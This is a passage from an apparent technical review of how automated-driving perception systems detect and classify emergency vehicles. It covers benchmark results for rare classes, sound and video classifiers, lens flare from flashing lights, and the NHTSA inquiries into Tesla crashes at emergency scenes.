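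The figures for emergency vehicles are also less precise than they look. If the 687 boxes are spread evenly over the scenes, the test scenes contain just over a hundred of them, from far fewer vehicles. One police car that stays in view for a whole scene could shift the AP by several points. This might explain the difference between 1.5 and 6.9, but the difference between 6.9 and 88.6 is much too large.

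Frequency matters, but it does not fully explain the differences in accuracy between classes. All the classes in the medium group have between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, yet CMT's AP in that group ranges from 34.1 for things people push or pull, such as shopping trolleys and bins, to 76.4 for buses. *MambaFusion* (2026) has a similar spread on the ten standard classes, with 86.7 for motorcycles and 32.8 for construction vehicles, and attributes the low score partly to the varied shapes of construction vehicles. Buses look more alike than construction vehicles such as excavators and cement mixers do.

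CenterPoint scored 3.5 on the rare group in nuScenes and 30.2 on the rare group in Argoverse 2. Ma and colleagues suggest that the Argoverse 2 score is higher because that dataset has more examples of each rare class. This is plausible, but the two groups contain different classes, and those in Argoverse 2 may be easier to recognise.

### Different results from the same data

Training data alone does not determine how well a detector learns a rare class, because detectors trained on the same recordings can differ widely on the same classes. DeepInteraction and CMT both use the camera and lidar data in nuScenes, but their AP for pushchairs is 30.9 and 0.9 respectively. YOLOv7 and DINO, which work on camera images, also trained on the same driving images after similar pretraining on general photographs. When the task was only to draw boxes in the image, Ma and colleagues measured an mAP on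 the rare group of 7.1 for YOLOv7 and 15.9 for DINO.

The last layers of CenterPoint are usually several detector heads, which are small networks that turn the shared features into boxes and classes. Each head handles a group of classes of similar size and shape. To cover all 18 classes, Ma and colleagues first used seven heads, one of which handled emergency vehicles together with pushchairs, debris, scooters and shopping trolleys. They then kept the same training recordings but replaced the seven heads with one that all the classes share, apart from a final layer for each class.

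| Class | Seven grouped heads | One shared head |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 82.4 | 88.1 |
| Truck | 49.4 | 62.7 |
| Emergency vehicle | 0.1 | 10.3 |
| Pushchair | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Police officer | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Child | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean of all 18 classes | 31.2 | 39.2 |

The network's design caused much of the poor performance on emergency vehicles, an average precision (AP) of 0.1, though they were also rare in the training data. A head that handles only rare and dissimilar objects has many weights to train on few examples, while a shared head can use what it learns from half a million cars and trucks.

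The comparison does not isolate this effect, because two other things changed. The shared head is wider, with 512 filters against 64 in each head of the original design, and Ma and colleagues stopped detections of one class from suppressing overlapping detections of another. Detectors normally keep only the most confident of several overlapping boxes. Rare classes tend to have lower scores, so an "adult" box can eliminate a correct "child" box, which is one way a low prior can lower AP.

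However, suppression probably explains little of the gain for emergency vehicles. Ma and colleagues describe it as acting within each group, and cars were in a different group from emergency vehicles. Children and police officers did share a group with adults, so they had the most to gain from the change, but their AP hardly moved. The remaining explanations are the sharing and the extra width, whose effects the experiment cannot separate. On the ten standard classes, where the grouping was sensible, the shared head improved mAP only from 64.0 to 64.8, so the seven-group arrangement may have been unusually poor.

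nuScenes has more labelled children than emergency vehicles, yet all the detectors in the first table except BEVFormer and DeepInteraction do worse on children, so rarity alone does not explain the errors. Ma and colleagues suspect that size and distance are hard to separate in a camera image. An object's height in the image is proportional to its real height divided by its distance, so a 1.2-metre child 10 metres away appears exactly as tall as a 1.8-metre adult 15 metres away. Lidar measures distance, but few of its pulses hit something as small as a child. More pictures of children would not remove this ambiguity, but they might teach a model to use other cues, such as body proportions.

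More data helped when Ma and colleagues tested it on its own. They added images from nuImages, a related collection with boxes drawn only in the camera picture, to the training set of the camera detector in their late-fusion system. The mAP of the rare group rose from 14.4 to 18.6, while that of the common group stayed at 77.1. A better design also helped, raising the AP for emergency vehicles by ten points without new recordings. But even with the shared head, the AP of 10.3 for emergency vehicles is far below the 88.1 for cars.

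### Results from 2026

More recent detectors have narrowed the gap, mainly by using models trained outside driving. In *FOMO-3D*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026) combined lidar with OWLv2, an image detector trained on more than ten billion pairs of images and text. Their detector scored 27.6 mAP on the rare group, compared with 20.0 for Ma and colleagues' late fusion and 4.8 for CMT. On the common group it scored 79.9, the same as CMT. The AP for children rose from 8.8 to 29.8, so the ambiguity between size and distance had not set a firm limit. *FOMO-3D* does not give a separate AP for emergency vehicles.

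To test whether the web data was responsible, Yang and colleagues replaced OWLv2 with a detector trained on nuImages, where rare classes are about as rare as in nuScenes. The rare group's mAP fell to 12.2, while the common group's stayed almost the same, at 80.1. This fits the idea that cars already have enough examples and rare classes do not. But the replacement was also a different kind of model, which may explain some of the drop.

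Camera-only detectors show the same pattern, with lower scores. Vo and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, to guide the training of one such detector. Its mAP rose from 3.2 to 6.0 on the rare group but fell from 53.3 to 50.9 on the common group. With a larger image network that had already been trained on a great deal of web data, mAP reached 20.8 on the rare group and 62.1 on the common group.

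Web training can supply knowledge that driving data lacks, but this helps only if the rest of the system uses it. Yang and colleagues show a scene in which the lidar-only detector labelled an emergency vehicle as a car, while OWLv2 identified it correctly. The final stage, trained on nuScenes and its half a million cars, combined the two results and lost the correct label.

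## Confusing ambulances, fire engines and police vehicles

The final stage of *FOMO-3D* lost the label "emergency vehicle" but still detected a vehicle in the right place, so a car using it could have steered around the vehicle. Whether that is enough depends on what the emergency vehicle was doing. A perception system may have to determine whether an object is a vehicle, whether it is an emergency vehicle, whether it is active (has its warning lights flashing), and whether it is an ambulance, a fire engine or a police vehicle. Published accuracy figures often combine these distinctions, although some matter much more to a driver than others.

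### What each answer changes for a driver

The car only needs to recognise an object as a vehicle to keep its distance, and knowing that the vehicle is an ambulance changes little by itself. For example, an ambulance returning to its station with its emergency lights off stops at red lights like other traffic, so a car can safely treat it as a van.

The duty to give way begins when the emergency vehicle is active. *Emergency Vehicles Audio Detection and Localization in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a study from the Chinese technology company Baidu, describes the rule as yielding to emergency vehicles with active sirens. But a car can't rely on sirens alone, because emergency vehicles sometimes drive with their lights on and their sirens off, particularly at night, as *A 360° Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues,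 2026) points out.

Drivers have the same general duty towards all three types, so confusing them usually does little harm. Police vehicles are the main exception. Police officers who flash their lights behind a driver may want to get past, or they may be ordering the driver to stop. A driverless car that mistook the police car for an ambulance might pull over, wait for it to pass, and then drive off. The type of vehicle can also matter at the scene of an incident, where a parked police car may be closing the road and a fire engine may have hoses lying across it.

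The labels in a training set limit which of these distinctions a model can learn. *CAR* (2021) proposes extra labels for Cityscapes, a collection of street images, with separate fields for each vehicle's form (such as van, truck or bus), type (police, ambulance, fire, construction or none of these) and lights (on, off or emergency). A model trained on these labels could in principle get one field wrong and still get the other two right. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a newer driving dataset, uses an AI model to sort vehicles, with instructions to choose exactly one of seven options for each. Police cars, ambulances and fire engines share one option, and the instructions include no question about lights, so an ambulance responding to an emergency gets the same label as a parked one.

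Aurora's labels record a vehicle's type and activity separately. Fan and colleagues explain that labellers could tell from a single frame whether a bulb was lit, but needed the surrounding video to decide whether a beacon was flashing. A model that works on one photograph therefore cannot fully determine whether a vehicle is active.

Several systems designed for cars, including Aurora's model and Baidu's, don't identify the type of emergency vehicle. Baidu's outputs only whether there is a siren, its direction and its distance. Some research that does distinguish ambulances from police cars has a different purpose, such as changing traffic lights for an approaching emergency vehicle.

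### Shape, paint, lamps and sirens

Body shape is a poor cue for recognizing an ambulance, though a good one for a large fire engine. *Providing a model for the issue of multi-period ambulance location* (2022) lists three common ambulance builds: a truck with a separate patient compartment, a van in which the patient and driver share one space, and a van chassis with a box mounted on it. Lidar would have trouble distinguishing the second type from a delivery van. A single city's fleet can vary even more. According to *Modelling Metropolitan-area Ambulance Mobility under Blue Light Conditions* (2018), London's ambulance service had about 400 ambulances, typically converted commercial trucks, along with 200 fast response units and some motorcycles and bicycles. A detector that has learned to recognize an ambulance as a large box on wheels will miss the fast response units, motorcycles and bicycles.

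Paint and lettering reveal more about a vehicle's type, but they vary from place to place. Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues note that emergency vehicles can look different even in neighbouring municipalities. Lettering is also legible only at close range. Aurora's system accepts vehicles as little as 18 pixels wide, and at that size each of the nine letters in "AMBULANCE" would be two pixels wide even if the word spanned the whole vehicle.

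A country's paint scheme is a harder problem than the chance coincidences described in the previous section, because most of those disappear as the number of ambulances in the training data grows. If every ambulance in a country is yellow, the rule "a yellow van is an ambulance" fits the training data perfectly, however many ambulances it includes. The loss therefore doesn't push the model towards a rule that would also work abroad. More recordings from the same country don't help, but a few from another country might.

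To measure whether a model has learned the type of emergency vehicle or the local paint, a tester can train it on vehicles from one country and test it on those of another. A fair comparison also needs a second model trained on the same number of examples from the second country, since unfamiliar streets, cameras and weather could lower the score too. Most of the emergency-vehicle studies discussed here take their test and training examples from the same collection, so their scores don't show whether a model has learned the type or the paint.

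Emergency vehicles' lamps vary less between countries than their paint does, at least within Europe, where most emergency services use blue lamps. Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues, at the Universitat Politècnica de València, therefore avoided the problem of differing liveries by training a detector on a single class, a lit blue lamp. Their system counts any vehicle with one as an active emergency vehicle. Their 3,049 images come from YouTube videos of vehicles in Spain, the UK, Portugal, Italy, Hungary and Germany. Brightening the blue and bluish-white parts of each image before detection raised precision from 85.0% to 88.8% and recall from 82.8% to 86.4%. In road tests, the system detected lamps up to 70 metres away.

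These figures are for lamps. A vehicle usually has several lamps, and the system needs to find only one to detect the vehicle, so recall for vehicles can be higher. One standard detector in the comparison found 83.7% of the groups of lamps but 92.8% of the vehicles. Its precision was lower for vehicles (56.7%) than for groups of lamps (74.9%), because false detections also count for more when results are scored by vehicle.

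The approach relies on the colour of a vehicle's lights instead of its paint. In the United States, many ambulances and fire engines flash red, which a detector trained only on blue lamps has not learned to recognise. The images also all come from footage of emergency vehicles with their blue lights on, so the precision figures are weak evidence of how the system would perform on an ordinary evening among blue shop signs.

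*Frequency Tracking Features for Data-Efficient Deep Siren Identification* (2024) distinguishes three siren patterns, the two-tone, the wail and the yelp, and reports that sirens vary widely within each pattern and between countries. A siren's pattern can therefore help identify the type of vehicle only where the local emergency services use different patterns.

Baidu's siren detector was trained on a narrow set of data. Its engineers needed the exact position of the siren in every recording, which they could not get from real emergency vehicles, so they fitted a siren device to a second self-driving car and drove the two cars together. They recorded 20 hours with a siren and 10 hours without one. Sun and colleagues report a recall of 99.16% at distances of 10 to 50 metres. The test recordings were made on different days from the training recordings, but the siren presumably came from the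 same device. The system also removes sound outside the range from 500 to 1,800 hertz before the model receives it, so a siren with a lower main tone would lose part of its signal. The recall is good evidence that the system can detect that particular siren in wind and traffic noise, but much weaker evidence that it would detect a siren from another country.

### Combining sound and video

If paint and sirens are each ambiguous, using both might distinguish the vehicle types better. John and Dabaja (2026), in *AVNet*, tested this with ten-second YouTube clips from AudioSet, Google's sound collection, which labels sirens by type. They used about 2,528 clips for training and 281 for testing, in four classes: ambulance, fire engine, police car, and "road" (ordinary traffic sounds).

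John and Dabaja's model has three parts. The first processes the sound as a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis and pitch on the other. The second processes ten video frames, one from each second, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The third combines each frame with the sound from the same second. They first trained separate sound and video models, then used the outputs of those models as extra training targets for the combined model. A clip's label gives only the right answer, but a trained sound model might score a police siren as 72% "police car", 15% "ambulance" and 6% "road". The combined model can learn from this that police sirens are more like ambulance sirens than like traffic noise.

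Each part produces its own answer, so John and Dabaja could compare them on the same test clips:

| Class | Test clips | Sound | Video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 61 | 34.4% | 34.4% | 63.9% |
| Fire engine | 70 | 65.7% | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| Police car | 74 | 64.9% | 54.1% | 78.4% |
| Road | 76 | 56.6% | 56.6% | 65.8% |
| All | 281 | 56.2% | 51.6% | 66.6% |

Sound and video each identified 21 ambulance clips correctly on their own, which is not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. Using both raised the number to 39. The model could not easily have reached 39 by picking the better of the two answers each time. That would have given about 35 correct clips if the successes of sound and video were unrelated, and at most 42 if they never both got the same ambulance right. The part of the model that combines sound and video has probably learned something about ambulances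 that neither of the other parts can use alone.

For fire engines, adding video to sound lowered the score from 65.7% to 57.1%. John and Dabaja suggest that unclear pictures of fire engines caused errors in the part of the system that combined sound and video. But the drop is only six clips out of 70 and could be due to chance.

Ambulances are the rarest of the three types in driving data, but a shortage of examples doesn't explain their weak result in this experiment. John and Dabaja don't report how many training clips they had of each type, but they split the clips at random, so the training set should have roughly the same proportions as the test set, or about 550 clips of ambulances and 670 of police cars. In the previous section's invented example, where ten times as many examples add ten percentage points, that difference would be worth less than one point. The gap between police cars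 and ambulances from sound alone is 30 points. A small training set may well have lowered all the scores, particularly as John and Dabaja trained the model from scratch, but it can't explain why ambulances did so much worse than the rest.

John and Dabaja explain the result by saying that an ambulance looks like a white van at 64 by 64 pixels and that its siren overlaps in pitch with a fire engine's. This is plausible, but they don't publish a confusion matrix, which would show whether the model labelled ambulance pictures as "road" and ambulance sirens as "fire engine". They also describe the fire engine's siren as unlike the others, which fits poorly with the idea that it is easy to confuse with an ambulance's.

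The two claims could both be true if the model outputs "fire engine" in uncertain cases. The accuracy for each class is its recall, so this would raise the figure for fire engines and lower it for ambulances, even if the model were not good at telling them apart. If the combined part outputs "ambulance" more often in uncertain cases, it would correctly identify more ambulances and fewer fire engines, which is what happened. The precision for each class would show whether this explanation is right.

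The labels are another weakness. An AudioSet label shows that a sound occurs somewhere in the clip, but not when, and the vehicle may never be in the picture. For fire-engine sirens, Google checked ten randomly chosen videos and found eight labels accurate. If a fifth of the labels in the test were wrong, even a perfect model would score only about 80%. But with only ten videos checked, the true label accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. Google also warns that the larger, unbalanced part of the collection may be much worse. Most of the fire engines in *AVNet* must come from that part, because the experiment used about 700 of them, judging by the test set's proportions, and the two better-checked parts of AudioSet hold 121.

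Shrinking the frames to 64 pixels also erases lettering and most stripes. At one frame per second, the model can detect whether a lamp is lit in each frame, but not whether it is flashing.

John and Dabaja also used the test clips to choose which version of the model to report. They measured the combined part's accuracy on those clips after each of 50 rounds of training and kept the most accurate version. Some of that version's lead is luck, so the 66.6% is probably too high. The choice also favours the combined part over the other two, because their scores come from the round in which the combined part did best. With 281 clips, chance alone moves a score by two or three points, so choosing the version this way could explain part of the ten-point lead over sound but could hardly explain the 30-point gain on ambulances.

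False alarms may be the most worrying result in the table for a car. With sound and video together, the model misclassified ordinary traffic as one of the three types of emergency vehicle in 26 of 76 "road" clips, or about a third.

### High scores on photographs

Studies that use only photographs report much better results. In *A Transfer-Learning-Based Approach for Emergency Vehicle Detection*, Ashir (2022) took a public collection of vehicle pictures labelled emergency or non-emergency and divided the emergency pictures into ambulances, fire engines and police cars. He then retrained only the last layers of an existing detector. The AP was 89 for ambulances, 96 for fire engines and 98 for police cars.

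His confusion matrix gives a less flattering picture, because it describes what the detector outputs at one threshold instead of averaging over all of them:

| True class | "Fire engine" | "Ambulance" | "Police car" | "Ordinary car" | No detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engine | 81% | 4% | 4% | 0% | 10% |
| Ambulance | 3% | 76% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Police car | 1% | 4% | 85% | 3% | 6% |
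| Ordinary car | 0% | 1% | 6% | 91% | 3% |

Ambulances have the lowest recall of the three emergency types, and Ashir's detector misclassifies them as ordinary cars more often than it does the other two. Ambulances also had the lowest recall in *AVNet* with sound or video alone, but not with both together. The difference between ambulances and police cars may be due to chance, however. Ashir gives the number of images variously as 2,352, 1,000 and about 8,000. If 1,000 is right, using a fifth of them for testing would give perhaps 50 test images of each class.

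Akdag and colleagues' best model recognised every ambulance and fire engine in its test, but its task was easier because it only assigns a class to a picture of one vehicle, while Ashir's model also has to find the vehicle. The remaining errors were mainly between police cars and military police cars. The best model got two of 147 police cars and two of 96 military police cars wrong, and another model got six and five wrong, respectively. Akdag and colleagues explain that the two types look almost identical from the front and differ in colour only at the back. This fits the idea that the models rely on paint, since most of their errors are between two types with similar paint. Confusing these two types hardly matters to a driver, so an average over all classes understates how well the model makes the distinctions that matter for driving.

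There is good reason to doubt that such scores would carry over to the road. The best detector that Ma and colleagues tested on nuScenes had an AP of 21.4 for emergency vehicles, even though it didn't have to tell the types apart. It also had to locate each vehicle in three dimensions, so the comparison is loose, but it reached 86.3 for cars under the same rules. Part of the gap between the earlier scores and the nuScenes result probably comes from the close-up views that are common in web photographs.

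False alarms would be a problem too. Ashir's detector mistook 7% of ordinary cars for emergency vehicles. With 700 cars for each emergency vehicle, roughly the ratio of boxes in nuScenes, that would mean about 49 false alarms for each actual emergency vehicle. Combining many frames, as Aurora does, would remove some of them, but it wouldn't help with a white car whose roof rack looks like a light bar in every frame.

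### Emergency vehicles taken for cars

nuScenes provides evidence from the road itself. Ma and colleagues made a confusion matrix for a detector that finds objects with lidar and discards those that a camera-based detector doesn't confirm. For each labelled object, they took the detections within two metres of its centre and counted which classes the detector had given them. They did this separately for three groups, which are vehicles, pedestrians, and movable objects such as barriers.

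The detector most often mistook the rare classes in each group for that group's most common class. It tended to label police officers as adults and emergency vehicles as cars. It also mistook trucks and construction vehicles for cars more often than for anything else. This is what one would expect if the detector had learned how common each class is in ordinary traffic, where a vehicle that is hard to identify is nearly always a car.

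The result is weaker evidence about ambulances than it seems, because Ma and colleagues use a single class for emergency vehicles, and police vehicles make up about 93% of its boxes. A police car has the body of an ordinary car, and lidar barely registers its paint, so the detector would be expected to mistake it for a car. An ambulance is more likely to be mistaken for a truck, which is how nuScenes classes vans of that size and larger lorries, but there are only 49 ambulance boxes, so these errors would hardly show in the matrix. The method also leaves out vehicles that the detector missed or assigned to one of the other two groups.

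A better camera detector improved the detection of emergency vehicles, as expected if paint is what separates a police car from other cars. Ma and colleagues combined the same lidar detector with either YOLOv7 or DINO as the camera detector. The AP for emergency vehicles was 10.4 with YOLOv7 and 16.2 with DINO. For cars it barely differed, at 86.9 and 86.1, because cars have a distinctive shape.

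### Which mistakes should count less

Ordinary AP penalizes all misclassifications equally, whether a detector labels an ambulance as a fire engine or as a traffic cone. Ma and colleagues argue that detecting a child but labeling it as an adult is better than missing the child, and they propose a second score, hierarchical mAP, that accounts for how closely two classes are related.

Hierarchical AP uses a tree of classes. The tree divides all objects into vehicles, pedestrians and movable objects, and divides each of these groups into individual classes. The distance between two classes is the number of levels up to the nearest group that contains both. It is 1 for an emergency vehicle and a car, and 2 for an emergency vehicle and an adult. At distance 0, hierarchical AP is the same as ordinary AP. At distance 1, a detection that lies on an object of another class in the same group counts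 as neither correct nor false.

Suppose a test has five emergency vehicles, and a detector outputs "emergency vehicle" six times. In descending order of confidence, it gives that label to a police car, a taxi, an ambulance, a delivery van, a fire engine and a shop awning. It labels the other two emergency vehicles as cars. Precision at the three correct detections is 100%, 67% and 60%, and the two mislabeled emergency vehicles count as zero, so the average precision (AP) over the five vehicles is 45%. If the evaluator ignores the taxi and the van, precision is 100% at all three correct detections, and the AP rises to 60%.

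For the emergency-vehicle class, the evaluator ignores false alarms on other vehicles, but the two emergency vehicles that the detector labelled as cars still count as zero. That error instead improves the score for the class "car", because the evaluator now ignores two false "car" detections. This differs slightly from the partial credit that Ma and colleagues describe, and a reader who wants to know how many children a detector found but labelled as adults needs the confusion matrix.

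The score works well for diagnosing false alarms. With the combined lidar and camera system, the AP for pushchairs rose from 37.7 at distance 0 to 51.5 at distance 1, and for children from 8.8 to 16.2. Distance 2, where confusion with any class is not penalized, added less than a point in both cases, so most of the confusions were between related classes. Ma and colleagues report these scores for ten selected classes, which do not include emergency vehicles.

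The idea's weakness for emergency vehicles is its tree, which puts them at distance 1 from a car or a truck because they are physically similar and a car has to avoid hitting any of them. To give way correctly, however, a car has to distinguish vehicles that have priority from those that don't. A tree built for that purpose would put ambulances, fire engines and police vehicles on one branch and vans on another.

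The choice changes the results, as one can see by adding up the figures in Ashir's confusion matrix in three ways:

| True class | Correct type | Any emergency type | Any vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engine | 81% | 89% | 89% |
| Ambulance | 76% | 86% | 93% |
| Police car | 85% | 90% | 93% |

In the last column, an ambulance labelled as an ordinary car counts as a success, which is reasonable for avoiding a collision. The middle column is the better guide to whether a car would give way, and there the detector fails on 14% of ambulances. Most of these studies report the measure in the first column, where the failure rate is 24%. Ten points of that are ambulances labelled as fire engines or police cars, which most drivers would respond to in the same way as an ambulance.

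Even the better tree doesn't fit every case. Mistaking a police car for an ambulance can matter when the police want the driver to stop, and mistaking an ambulance for a van is harmless when its lamps are off. To score errors by their effect on giving way, a tester would also need to know which vehicles were active at the time. Aurora's labels record this for every moment of video.

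## How flashing emergency lights disrupt detection

Flashing lights show drivers that an emergency vehicle is active, and Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues built a detector that relies on them entirely. The lights can also make a detector lose the vehicle. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *PaniCar*, after a series of crashes in which Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit stopped emergency vehicles.

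### From the lens to the threshold

At night, a flashing lamp is far brighter than the vehicle under it. Some of its light scatters inside the camera's lens, partly because of scratches and manufacturing flaws, and lands on the part of the sensor where the vehicle's image forms. This scattered light, called lens flare, brightens and tints the vehicle's pixels, so their tones differ from those of the same car with its lights off, and the detector's confidence falls. In any frame where the confidence is below the threshold, the detector does not report the vehicle. When the lamp goes dark, the flare disappears and the confidence recovers.

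To check that the flashes were the cause, Feldman and colleagues pointed a light sensor at one of the lamps. The lamp flashed about 1.3 times a second, and the confidence scores of all four detectors they tested rose and fell at the same rate. With the lamp off, neither the measured light nor the scores fluctuated at that rate.

### Eight cameras and four detectors

Feldman and colleagues fitted ordinary cars with emergency lights bought online and filmed them, mostly in the dark, with seven commercial driver-assistance systems and a smartphone. Two of the systems were built into cars, a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and a car from an unnamed manufacturer, and five were add-on cameras. The phone, a Samsung Galaxy S22 Ultra, recorded the tests of ambient light, lamp colour, shutter speed and distance. The researchers then ran the videos through four freely available detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and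 Faster R-CNN) trained on COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs. They had no access to Tesla's own detector, so the study does not establish what caused the Tesla crashes.

In the main test, the Tesla's camera filmed a white Honda Civic for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it dropped repeatedly, falling below 0.4 in YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN. SSD's confidence was 0.98 in one frame with the lights off and 0.03 in another with them on. The detectors recognised the same Civic easily when its lights were off, so unfamiliar paint or an unusual body can't explain the drop.

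The size of the effect varied greatly between sets of lights. Faster R-CNN still gave the car a score above 0.9 in about 90% of frames with a set of blue lights, but a fifth of its scores were below 0.4 with a set of red and blue lights. Colour is probably not the reason, since blue, yellow and red lights had similar effects in a separate test. The two sets may have differed in brightness or flash pattern.

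Darkness also affects detection. Feldman and colleagues used the phone to make ten recordings of a car with its emergency lights on as evening fell. Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in the brightest recording and 0.59 in complete darkness. A score of 0.59 would still pass a threshold of 0.5, so a detector doesn't always lose a vehicle with flashing lights, even at night.

The study tried Faster R-CNN with three different trackers, which can bridge gaps between detections, but the confidence scores dipped just as they did without a tracker. It does not report whether the trackers lost the car altogether, which matters more for braking. At 1.3 flashes a second, each cycle lasts 0.77 seconds. If the score were below the threshold for a fifth of each cycle, the gap would last about 0.15 seconds, and a car at 108 km/h would travel less than five metres in that time. A gap that short is dangerous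 mainly if the software that acts on the detections needs an unbroken run of them before it brakes.

The distance test also covered only close range, with the phone 3 to 30 metres from the car. At 108 km/h a driver covers 30 metres in one second, which is too little time to stop, so the most important distances for motorway driving remain untested.

Someone could also use such lights deliberately, to make a driver-assistance system miss a vehicle.

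### Removing the flare and retraining the detector

Feldman and colleagues propose a repair called Caracetamol. One model removes the flare from each frame and passes the cleaned image to a retrained copy of the detector. The original detector still processes the original frame, and a final step combines the two sets of detections so that the repair doesn't lose anything the original detector would have found.

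The retraining images came from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images that, according to the study, has no active emergency lights at night. A script therefore added a red or blue glow at a random place in each of about 27,500 night images. Few if any of these images showed an emergency vehicle, so the detector was learning to cope with flare in ordinary traffic. The test used YouTube videos of real emergency vehicles.

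The table gives the average confidence for cars in the test, with the share of scores above 0.5 in brackets:

| Detector | Original | Flare removal only | Retraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 (71%) | 0.63 (71%) | 0.80 (91%) | 0.81 (95%) |
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 (51%) | 0.48 (46%) | 0.54 (89%) | 0.71 (100%) |
| SSD | 0.49 (47%) | 0.46 (39%) | 0.40 (27%) | 0.56 (56%) |

Flare removal on its own did not help any of the three detectors. Four existing flare-removal methods did no better. With them, Faster R-CNN averaged between 0.44 and 0.59, below its 0.63 on untreated video. A cleaned image may look better to a person but still contain traces of processing that were absent from the detector's training data.

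Retraining provided nearly all of the improvement for Faster R-CNN. YOLOv3 needed both parts, and retraining alone made SSD worse. The result for YOLOv3 also depends on the threshold. Retraining alone raised the share of its scores above 0.5 from 51% to 89%, but lowered the share above 0.7 from 33% to 1%. If the threshold stayed at 0.7, the retrained detector would miss almost every car in the test.

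These figures have two serious weaknesses. They omit false alarms, so a detector that became more confident about everything, including empty road, would score well. They also lack a comparison with a detector retrained on the same driving images without the added glow. The original detectors were trained on general photographs, so some of the gain may come from training on more images of traffic at night.

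The flare removal method is at least fast enough to be practical. On a desktop graphics card, it took 5 milliseconds per frame, and YOLOv3 with flare removal processed 38 frames a second. Three of the four existing methods took 40 milliseconds or more just to remove flare.

### A gap in the data or a limit of the camera

Suppose a car's dark bumper has a brightness of 20 in a night image and its paler bonnet has 60, on a scale that ends at 255. Flare that adds 150 to both raises them to 170 and 210. The image looks very different, but the edge between bumper and bonnet remains, and a detector trained on enough such images could learn to use it. Flare that adds 250 pushes both to the limit of 255, erasing the edge. More training data can close the coverage gap in the first case, but no amount of training on camera images will restore an edge that the sensor failed to record.

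Retraining improved Faster R-CNN's scores, which suggests that much of the effect comes from gaps in the training data. The share of scores below 0.5 fell from 29% to 9%, although the camera and test videos stayed the same. If flare had erased the cars from those frames, a retrained detector should not have been able to find them. This assumes that the higher scores reflect better recognition, which can't be confirmed without false-alarm figures. SSD's results show that adding the right kind of image to the training data doesn't help every detector.

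Other results, all from the phone's recordings, suggest an optical cause. Slower shutter speeds, which let in more light per frame, made the scores less stable. Faster R-CNN scored best at 10 metres and worse when the car was closer or farther away. Feldman and colleagues explain that at 3 metres the lights saturated much of the image, and that at 30 metres they hid the car, which filled less than 1% of the frame. For these cases, a different exposure or another sensor is more promising than more labelled images. Lidar, for instance, supplies its own light, so it does not depend on how bright the car looks to a camera.

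The two causes are also connected, since flare makes these images unusual. Researchers could test each cause's share more fairly by filming the same vehicles at night, with lights on and off, at distances of up to a few hundred metres. They could then retrain one detector with the lit recordings and another without them, and compare the two detectors' recall and false alarms.

Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining nine crashes in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving failed to alert drivers quickly in conditions such as fog, dust and sun glare. The investigation concerns reduced visibility in general, not emergency lights. It covers 3.2 million vehicles, which rely on cameras alone. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 and has since upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall.

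### Teslas and stopped emergency vehicles

NHTSA opened its inquiry into crashes at emergency scenes on 13 August 2021 with a preliminary evaluation, PE21-020. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists eleven crashes since January 2018, which injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked with flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. In the earliest, a Model S ran into the back of a fire engine parked along a freeway in Culver City, California. According to *NHTSA Opens Investigation into Tesla Crashes Involving Autopilot* (Krick, 2021), the NTSB found that the driver had relied too heavily on Autopilot.

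Early in its inquiry, on 31 August, NHTSA (2021) asked Tesla how its system detected flashing lights and how low light affected detection. In late September, Tesla sent a software update to some of its cars. According to a 12 October letter from NHTSA (2021), the update's stated purpose was to detect flashing emergency lights in low light, then alert the driver and change the car's speed while Autopilot is on. In the letter, NHTSA asked which incidents had prompted the update, whether it would have changed the outcome of the earlier crashes, and whether Tesla would file a recall.

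The update shows that Tesla saw room for improvement in recognising the lights, but not that the lights had been obscuring the vehicles. NHTSA's later summaries mention the request but not Tesla's answers. HotHardware's *Tesla Takes Action To Remedy Its Autopilot Accident Issues With Emergency Vehicles* reports that the owner's manual still warned that the cars "may not detect lights from emergency vehicles in all situations". It also notes that some of the crashes happened in daylight, when flare has much less effect.

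On 8 June 2022, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. By then it had added six crashes and removed one, in which the struck vehicle was parked out of traffic with no lights on. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes the remaining sixteen, not all of which involved emergency vehicles. In one of them, in Mount Pleasant, South Carolina, the Tesla hit a truck carrying a crash cushion for roadworks.

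All sixteen crashes happened on motorways or similar roads. In most of them the car gave a collision warning immediately before impact, and in about half the automatic emergency brakes activated. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the collision. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In all eleven crashes for which NHTSA had detailed data, the driver's hands were on the wheel, but the driver did not try to avoid the collision between five and two seconds before it.

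The warnings suggest that the cars usually did detect an obstacle, but far too late. This could happen if the detector kept losing the vehicle as its lights flashed, or if the system responds slowly to any stationary vehicle, lit or unlit. Telling these explanations apart would require data on how often Teslas hit stopped vehicles with and without flashing lights, relative to how often they encountered each kind at night. NHTSA's summaries do not include this comparison. Feldman and colleagues also do not explain why the radar fitted to some of the cars did not prevent the crashes.

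When the researchers sent their findings to NHTSA, the agency replied that it knew of driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights in some circumstances. This supports the general concern, but NHTSA did not name a manufacturer or a cause. Tesla treated the report as one about deliberate interference, which it said was not covered by its reward programme for finding security flaws.

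### The recall and the query that followed

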